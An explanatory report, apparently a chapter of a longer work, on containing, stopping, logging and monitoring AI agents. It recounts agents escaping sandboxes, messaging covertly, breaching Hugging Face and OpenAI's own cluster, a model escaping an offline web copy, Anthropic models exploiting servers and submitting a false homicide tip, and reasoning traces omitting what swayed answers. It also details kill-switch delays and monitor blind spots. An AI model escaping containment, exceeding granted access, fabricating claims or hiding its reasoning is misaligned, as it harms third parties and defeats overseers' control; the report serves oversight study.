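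Liu and colleagues then built a fuller harness called BATS. It has the model keep its plan as a checklist, test each proposed answer against every clue in the question, and use the remaining budget to decide whether to dig deeper or try another line. With the same model and the same limit of 100, BATS scored 24.6%. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its check scored 18.7%. Removing the planning and checking from that version lowered the score to 14.6%, the same as with the display alone. So about half of the gain over the plain agent came from using the leftover budget for new attempts.

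These models date from 2025, and newer ones may not need to be told to keep searching. Other parts of the harness improved the answers without further training of the model, but the cap alone did not. The model still wrote the plans and judged the answers.

### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI had trouble with agents that did not give up while it was testing how well several models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

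Both limits on reach failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service that they needed for ordinary work. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

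According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between July 13 and July 19 they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

Much of this began with exercises that may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not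 have improved their scores.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this work with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their account mainly covers July 7 to 13. It leaves out the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, for which OpenAI is the main source.

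The break-in also affected the limits on quantity. OpenAI found that communication let the agents pool work and computing power across runs that were supposed to be separate. A budget for each run limits the total effort put into a goal only if runs cannot share these resources. Once the agents could divide up the work, the group could put far more effort into a single goal than anyone had approved, even if every run stayed within its own budget.

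### Pauses and a second escape

OpenAI first stopped running its research models wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume case by case. In August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

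OpenAI also built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web where models could practise searching and browsing without touching live sites. On September 20 a research model in training escaped it. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the model's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model tried other ways to get an answer until it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. The training rewards already penalised this behaviour.

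OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a written argument that the training was safe enough to run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but the monitor caught it, as assumed, raising an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

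OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming on October 1, it had teams of agents look for ways to escape containment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors. The statement does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines, and a way to pass messages to one another through the hardware.

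OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around the whole cluster. It also reports that OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get out or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian report, notes that OpenAI has not physically disconnected its equipment, because the work needs certain links. The claim that a model cannot get out therefore still depends on how well OpenAI has configured and tested those links.

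### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In September the monitor worked and the stop did not. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out the steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
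3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write and rewrite their own job code, and some of it would surely lack a working stop. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests.

This resembles the meter that checks before each expense, except that the permission can be out of date. The engines handle so many requests that they reuse stored permissions for a short time, so a job may keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop. If 1,200 agents, the number that used the message board in July, each acted once every five seconds (an assumed rate), they would take 8,400 actions in that time.

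OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a small system that issues a separate single-use permit for every action, and reports no actions after a halt had taken effect. The paper is one engineer's account of his own software and does not show that the method would work at the scale of OpenAI's research.

Deciding to stop the agents may take much longer than stopping them. OpenAI's rules, published in August, give staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. At the assumed rate, 1,200 agents take 432,000 actions in that time. A monitor can also send orders directly to Control Room, which removes the wait, but the monitor is a model and can be wrong, like the grading model in ArbiterOS.

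After a halt, a job's own program may continue even though it has lost access to the model, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports. If an agent has already started a script that copies files, Control Room does not stop the script, so the sandbox has to contain it. Control Room also cannot halt a model that somebody runs outside it. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that OpenAI keeps checking for such cases.

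### Strong agents or weak walls?

The July case can be read as evidence that outer limits are unreliable against capable agents. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI closed one route and rebuilt the shared service, which also wiped the agents' earlier messages. The agents were communicating again by July 8. Persistence seems to matter as much as skill. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had observed earlier systems tending to stop when they met a restriction, while a model built for long tasks kept probing. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

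There is a lot of evidence for the other reading, that OpenAI built these particular limits badly. The service that the agents shared was not designed to keep its users apart. An internal team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what those signs meant. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later replayed the recorded activity under its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked at the time, since OpenAI had by then improved it with this incident in mind. Even so,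 a much less sensitive monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alert before the breach.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the harness and instructions used in its public products. In a later experiment, it found that adding them could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. This supports the second reading, but part of the effect presumably came from the model following its instructions, which it isn't guaranteed to do.

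Poorly built containment explains most of the damage in July. It is a less convincing answer to the general worry about capable agents, because every escape uses some flaw that can be blamed afterwards. A fairer test is whether competent people can close the escape routes when they have had a warning and time to act on it. By September OpenAI had had two months, a pause in training and every reason to be careful, and a model still got out through an error in the network settings. It reached only a chatbot, and the monitor detected the escape quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting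 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Containment measures like these are valuable because they make escapes rarer and slower and give a monitor time to act, but they don't provide the kind of guarantee that a spending cap does. A harness can enforce a $5 budget with a price list and a running total, whereas enforcing "no contact with the internet" requires identifying every route out, and OpenAI now relies on its own strongest models to find those routes. How much the containment can be trusted depends on whether those models can find the routes that the contained model would find, and whether they report them.

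## Audit trails: the European record-keeping duty and Anthropic's review of its logs

METR could reconstruct the July break-in at OpenAI because it had transcripts of what the agents did. Such a record lets people work out afterwards what happened, as long as nobody has altered it and somebody looks at it, but it doesn't stop an agent from doing anything.

A harness can write the record without help from the model, and the refund desk's harness can do so without understanding refunds.

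### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, makes record-keeping a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include programs that screen job applicants or score people's credit, several kinds of police and border-control software, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. A shop's refund assistant is not on the list. Three articles divide up the duty:

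- **Article 12** is about how the system is built. It must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its whole lifetime. The events have to be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use.
- **Article 19** makes the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
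- **Article 26** puts the same six-month minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates.

Other European or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the duties do not yet apply.

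Article 12 mostly leaves open what a log must contain. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. They need not include faces the system failed to match, so anyone investigating missed matches would need more than the legal minimum.

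None of the three articles mentions protecting the log against later changes, though engineers usually want that too. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as being able to reconstruct actions, decisions and failures and assign them to whoever or whatever was responsible. Its requirements for auditability include tamper-evident logs, traceable tool use and versioned policies. A bad entry would often embarrass the organisation that keeps the log, so outsiders have reason to ask for more than a promise that nobody edited it.

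### Chaining the entries together

The usual protection is a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from a piece of text. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result. To chain a log, the harness follows the same routine for every entry:

1. It writes the new entry and includes the hash of the entry before.
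2. It calculates the hash of the whole new entry, including that stored hash.
3. It keeps the result to put into the next entry.
4. Every so often, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside, such as an auditor.

A toy hash with three digits is enough to follow the procedure by hand. Multiply the stored fingerprint by 37, add the refund in dollars, and keep the last three digits. With an arbitrary starting value of 123, three refunds give this log:

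| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint of the entry before | Calculation | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $45 | 123 | 37 × 123 + 45 = 4,596 | 596 |
| 2 | Refund $80 | 596 | 37 × 596 + 80 = 22,132 | 132 |
| 3 | Refund $20 | 132 | 37 × 132 + 20 = 4,904 | 904 |

The harness sends 904 to the auditor.

Suppose an employee arranged the $80 refund for a friend and later changes entry 2 to $30. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 082, the last three digits of 37 × 596 + 30 = 22,082. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 132, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

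A careful forger would also replace the 132 in entry 3 with 082. The fingerprint of entry 3 then becomes 37 × 82 + 20 = 3,054, or 054, and the log is consistent again. In a log with a million entries, the forger would have to recalculate every entry after the altered one, which takes a computer very little time. But the auditor has a copy of the original final fingerprint, 904, which doesn't match 054. The auditor also needs this copy to detect the deletion of entry 3, because the first two entries would still be consistent with each other.

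A forger could change $80 to $1,080 without changing the toy hash, since 37 × 596 + 1,080 = 23,132 also ends in 132. There is no publicly known way to do this with SHA-256.

If the hash function is sound and the outside copy is genuine, the chain proves that the entries up to that copy are the same, and in the same order, as when the copy was made. It does not prove that the entries are true. If an agent under Agent-C wrongly records a customer's consent, the chain preserves the false entry. The chain also does not show why the model asked for a refund. The harness can store the model's reasoning trace with the request, but the trace may not reflect what produced the request.

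The chain also can't show that the harness recorded everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of whatever the filters flagged. Hash-chaining that log would not have helped, because the missing entries had never been in it. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

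### One log entry for every decision

A developer can make gaps in the log less likely by building the system so that nothing changes without an entry. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents such a design, called Agentic Redux. Its agents cannot change the system's shared data themselves. Each agent sees only the part it needs and proposes changes to a central program, the "meta-agent", which checks every proposal against rules called invariants. Despite its name, the meta-agent can be ordinary code.

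Sterling's example is another shared budget that agents can overrun by spending at the same moment. The budget is $100,000, and one agent proposes to spend $45,000 while the other proposes to spend $60,000. Under Agentic Redux, the meta-agent takes the proposals one at a time. It approves the first and logs the new state of the budget, then rejects the second and logs which rule it would have broken.

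Sterling proves two main results about the design. First, the shared data always satisfy the rules, whatever the agents propose. Second, each decision by the meta-agent adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds any, and the program never modifies an entry afterwards. In an ordinary system, logging is a separate step that a programmer can forget or a setting can turn off. Here the program makes the change and the log entry in the same operation.

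The "ontologies" in the title are formal descriptions of a field of work, written by a human expert. A language model derives the agents' roles and the rules from them. Sterling's design is for billing drug tests under Arizona's public health insurance. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days may have three detailed laboratory tests in a 90-day period, but after a positive result the limit is one every seven days. Suppose a patient has a laboratory test on March 23 and a positive quick test on March 26, and the clinic orders a second laboratory test the same day. The insurer will not pay for it, because the quick test has changed the patient's status. A billing agent with the old status would treat the test as covered. The meta-agent has access to the new status and can apply the right limit, provided that somebody has included that limit in the rules. If nobody has, the meta-agent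 wrongly approves the claim, and the log accurately records the approval.

Sterling states this and other assumptions explicitly. The proofs assume that the sandbox and the harness work, and that the harness faithfully records outside facts, such as whether a software company has released a security patch. A human supervisor who takes over a decision can break the rules, but must log the decision in the same format the meta-agent uses. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and Sterling caught errors in earlier versions of some of them. Because real software has bugs, Sterling recommends a separate monitoring layer to detect the behaviour the proofs rule out.

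"Never modified" describes what the program does. An administrator could still open the stored file and edit it, so a hash chain would be useful.

A larger gap is that the meta-agent logs only decisions about the shared data, and an agent may use tools before it proposes anything. If one of those tools is a web browser, the agent could submit a form on somebody else's website while gathering information, and the meta-agent would not log it. To close this gap, the developer would have to send every action with outside effects through the meta-agent, which is the old requirement that a reference monitor check every attempt.

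### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended model actions that it had found in records of its own tests and of its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

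In most of the cases, a model met an obstacle and worked around it. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, needed a university's online analysis tool, which was not working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model found a script on the university's server that returned any file it asked for, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw there that let it run commands on the server. Other cases look more like mistakes. In a test described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

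The Philadelphia case involved the same model, which had the task of making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

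Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later. It told the police on October 7, by their account, or October 8, by its own. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that, on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. A company can't notify anyone of an incident it hasn't noticed, so such a rule would have shortened this delay by nine or ten days at most.

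The harness had recorded the run in detail, but for 72 days nobody recognised what the record contained. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. Centrum.cz's Czech report, *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*, adds that this happened during a retrospective check of a wider set of records. Anthropic could quote the message, state which fields the model had left blank, and use the transcript to judge what the model had been trying to do.

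The police also had a record of the submission. After Anthropic contacted them, they found it among the website's tips, marked as spam and never forwarded (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Associated Press).

### Knowing what to look for

A simple program searching the logs would have had no obvious pattern to look for. The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. A search for the first four would have found nothing, and whether a false tip counts as "destructive" is a matter of judgement. In the log, the submission was an ordinary request to a website. A reader could recognise the problem only by understanding that the page was about a real killing, that the form went to the police, and that "the description" did not exist.

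A cruder rule, to report every form submitted to an outside website, would have flagged the tip on July 18, and a person could have read it the next morning. But somebody had to think of that rule first, and Anthropic had also overlooked forms when it wrote the instructions, which did not rule out submitting them.

Anthropic was already searching its transcripts for something else that summer. On July 23, five days after the false tip, it began reviewing its cybersecurity tests and found that models had broken into real companies' systems. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. Here too the transcripts contained the evidence, and news from a competitor seems to have prompted the company to read them.

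Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another search, which used automated monitors on recent tests of unreleased models, including cybersecurity tests. It looked for models that had escaped their sandboxes or used badly configured ones. That search would have missed the Philadelphia tip, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025 and had internet access as part of its task. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an action in real time and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, but the tip involved neither.

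People can't read this much text. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of one search in its title. At one minute per transcript and 2,000 working hours a year, reading them all would take about 4,000 people a full year. A program therefore has to read the logs first, and it has to be a model to find anything that a fixed rule can't describe. Its judgments are uncertain, like those of the judging models in ArbiterOS and DynaGuard, but reviewing old logs has an advantage over monitoring because someone can search the same records again later with a better model or a better question if the first search misses something.

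Whoever finds the right log entry still has to interpret it. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude had apparently been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it said further analysis could change its view. The police stressed the seriousness of an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide. Both can be right, because Anthropic was describing the model's purpose and the police what they had received, but only what the police received can be read directly from the record. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and argued that it showed the need for verification by outsiders, who would at least not be interpreting their own product's behaviour.

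After the review, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing. Anthropic had already found and understood those cases, so the test gives little evidence of how the tools would handle behaviour that nobody has described yet.

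A harness can thus do all the recording, and a hash chain can protect the records, without relying on the model's abilities. But noticing a false murder tip among millions of ordinary transcripts takes a reader, human or machine, that understands what a murder tip is. The European six-month minimum, had it applied, would have required the Philadelphia transcript to be kept until January 2027, which was long enough in this case. A company that deletes its logs after six months will lose the evidence of anything it hasn't thought to look for by then.

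## Readable reasoning: steps that are executed and steps that are only reported

An entry in the refund desk's log might show that the model looked up the order, read the returns policy and asked to refund $45. The harness handled each of these calls, so this execution trace is accurate as long as the harness works. The same entry can hold the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote before its request. Here, the model wrote that the kettle leaks and that a leak counts as a fault under the policy, so a refund is due. Even in a protected log, that text may not give the real reason. The customer had also threatened to post a bad review, and the model might have refused without the threat.

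Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what actually produced the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates two questions that researchers study under this name. The first is whether the answer depends on the written steps, so that changing the steps would change the answer. The second is whether the trace includes what in the question influenced the answer. A harness can settle the first question for some problems by running the steps itself, but the second is much harder to settle from outside the model.

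### A hint in the question

To test disclosure, researchers plant an influence themselves and look for it in the trace. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, under the title *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with 12 open-weight models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options.
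2. It answers the same question again, now with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. A second model reads those traces and judges whether each one acknowledges relying on the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, an acknowledgment of it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. In models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score, the hint appeared in fewer than 2% of traces.

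Young's models were newer, most of them released in late 2025 or early 2026, and they did better. Across 10,276 changed answers, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

| What the hint said | Traces that acknowledged it |
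|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag on the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth kind, a reordering of the options, changed too few answers to be worth comparing.

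These percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. When Young rescored the same traces with a keyword search, and three other judging models for unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and one model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 68.3% to 98.9%. A ranking of models by faithfulness could therefore change with the scoring method. Under every method, some traces leave out an influence that changed the answer, and they look no different from the traces that mention it.

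Which text the harness keeps also matters. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the trace, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. The search was crude (the word "source" counted as a reference to the data tag), but a gap that large suggests that a harness logging only final answers loses most of the evidence. Some companies give customers only a summary of the reasoning, in which case the harness cannot log the original.

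The researchers knew the hint had changed the answer because they had also asked the question without it. A monitor at the refund desk sees only one conversation, so it can't tell whether the threat of a bad review changed the decision, just as it couldn't with the customer's nationality. The shop can still rerun a few hundred old complaints with the threats deleted and count how many decisions change. It can also tamper with the traces. Young describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, which often changed the answer on some tasks and did so much less on others. Tests like these measure how a model tends to behave, but they can't show whether a particular trace reports the reasoning behind its answer.

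### Steps that a solver executes

In ordinary written reasoning, nothing ensures that the answer comes from the steps. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) shows a model solving a school maths problem and then giving the answer 0, a number that appears nowhere in its working. The paper describes a system designed to prevent this. The model only translates the question into a small program with comments in English, and a solver, such as a Python interpreter, computes the answer from the program.

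A problem from *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) shows the difference between executing a step and only reporting it. Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The three have $400 in total. How much does Carmen have?

A model reasoning in words would write something like this:

- Samantha has X + 25 and Daisy has X + 75.
- Together they have 3X + 100, which equals 400.
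- So 3X = 300 and X = 100.

Each line follows from the one before. But the model generated every line as text, including the last. It could have written "X = 100" after faulty steps, or arrived at 100 before it wrote anything.

With a solver, the model writes a program and stops:

```
total = 400
carmen = (total - (25 + 50 + 25)) / 3
```

Python computes 300 / 3 and returns 100. If somebody changes the total to 430, the answer becomes 110. The steps produce the answer on every run, and Python fully guarantees this even though it has no information about Carmen.

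The paper also includes a program in which a model left out the second 25. That program computes (400 − 75) / 3, or about $108.33, and the solver runs it as it would a correct one. The executed steps show exactly where the wrong answer came from. Daisy is $75 ahead of Carmen and Samantha is $25 ahead, so the formula has to subtract $100. The steps don't show why the model subtracted only $75, and Lyu and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim to have explained the translation. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition seems to be a requirement for correctness rather than faithfulness, because a program built on a misreading still shows accurately how its answer was computed, which helps whoever has to find the mistake.

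How much reasoning moves to the solver depends on the language of the translation. To write the formula for `carmen`, the model had to do the algebra first. It could instead state the relations and leave the algebra to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations:

```
samantha = carmen + 25
daisy = samantha + 50
carmen + samantha + daisy = 400
```

Each line now matches a phrase in the question, so a person can check the translation by reading it. The only part of the model's work left unexplained is how it understands three short sentences.

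Lyu and colleagues tested their method on ten sets of problems with Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, and it beat ordinary written reasoning on nine. The largest gain, 21.4% in relative terms, came on puzzles about family relationships. For these, the solver had a table of rules, including one that a daughter's son is a grandson, and applied the rules as often as necessary. So the solver supplied some reasoning that the model lacked, but only because somebody had written the rules.

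For other questions the solver had little to do. When the question was whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplied the densities of a pear and of water, and the program compared the two numbers. That comparison is faithful even if the model gets the pear's density wrong. The English comments are also a weak point, because nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code beside them. A reader who can't follow the code therefore has to trust the model's description of what it did.

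Translating a problem into symbols also loses some meaning. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. From the fact that Harry read *Walden*, a solver can't conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless the translation also states that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Some questions can hardly be translated at all, such as *FLARE*'s (2024) example of whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good.

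The refund desk has both kinds. A program can check that the customer bought the kettle 20 days ago and that the shop accepts returns for 30. It also needs a value for `is_faulty`, which the model fills in after reading the complaint. If the threat of a bad review led the model to write `True`, the program would run exactly as it does for an honest judgement. Executing the steps guarantees that the answer depends on them, but it doesn't reveal what influenced the model's judgement.

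### Tasks too long to do silently

Written reasoning may be worth reading even without a guarantee that it matches the steps the model executed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety groups, gives two reasons why a monitor that reads reasoning traces could catch misbehaviour.

They call the first one necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down and reads it back. The trace is the model's working memory, much as paper is for someone doing long division, and any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. Because these models learned from human writing, people can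 by default understand what they write there.

The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out reasoning they could have done silently. This habit may weaken with training, or a model may drop it when it has reason to hide something.

Taking the hint "the answer is C" requires no working memory, so the hint experiments measure the habit. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) used harder hints to test what happens when a model needs to write. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B difficult maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, and the problems were not multiple choice, which ruled out lucky guesses, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the hint. Some of the 131 hints stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the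 characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not use without writing out its working. Only three traces plausibly omitted both the working and any mention of the clue, and METR says it may have misclassified those three. When the clues were easy, traces often did not mention them, as in the earlier experiments.

METR's test is more lenient than the one Chen and colleagues applied. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A trace that multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and claims that the idea came from a dream passes METR's test, because it shows every step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The lenient standard seems right for a monitor looking for suspicious behaviour, since an unexpected sum credited to a dream would stand out. It is not good enough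 for a customer who wants to know the real reason for a refusal.

METR also tested whether a monitor could use such traces. A second model, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs that had relied on the clue. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not. If 10 out of 10,000 refund decisions were improper, a monitor with these rates would probably find all 10 and raise about 380 false alarms. A shop could have an employee review the 390 flagged cases, but it would not want to block 380 honest customers. METR needed an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them and work on the problem.

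A model has to write out its reasoning only for tasks that take long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that planning a sabotage or an escape probably does, but that other harmful actions may not. For example, the false homicide tip in Philadelphia took a few lines of text and a click. Korbak and colleagues also point out that a model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest silently, so written reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence of safety.

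### How training could spoil the evidence

Reasoning traces can show surprisingly clearly why a model is taking a harmful action. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that had fallen for a hidden instruction on a web page: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A refund desk using such a model would want to detect that sentence before the payment goes out.

The trace is candid because much of the model's training rewards a correct final result and ignores the text leading up to it. The trace can therefore contain things that training would have discouraged in an answer. Several changes could end this candour.

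More training that rewards only results might make a model's reasoning harder to read, because nothing in the reward keeps it in clear English. Young mentions DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from such rewards without first being trained on worked examples. Its reasoning traces mixed languages and were hard to read.

A developer could also reward the trace itself for being short or for containing nothing objectionable. The model may then learn to write acceptable traces without changing how it produces its answers. Even without such a reward, training a model to give pleasing answers can make its traces more pleasing too, because the same weights generate both.

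The builder of a harness can safely read the traces. Using what the monitor finds to correct the model's training is less safe, because after enough rounds the developer may have selected the behaviour that the monitor misses. Showing traces to customers has a similar drawback, since a company would then want them to look good. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against it. However, they think a developer might be justified in supervising the reasoning if that made a model much better behaved and its reasoning only slightly less readable.

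The last threat on their list is a new kind of model. Their argument from necessity depends on a transformer being able to send a result back to its lower layers only as text, and engineers can build models without that limit.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

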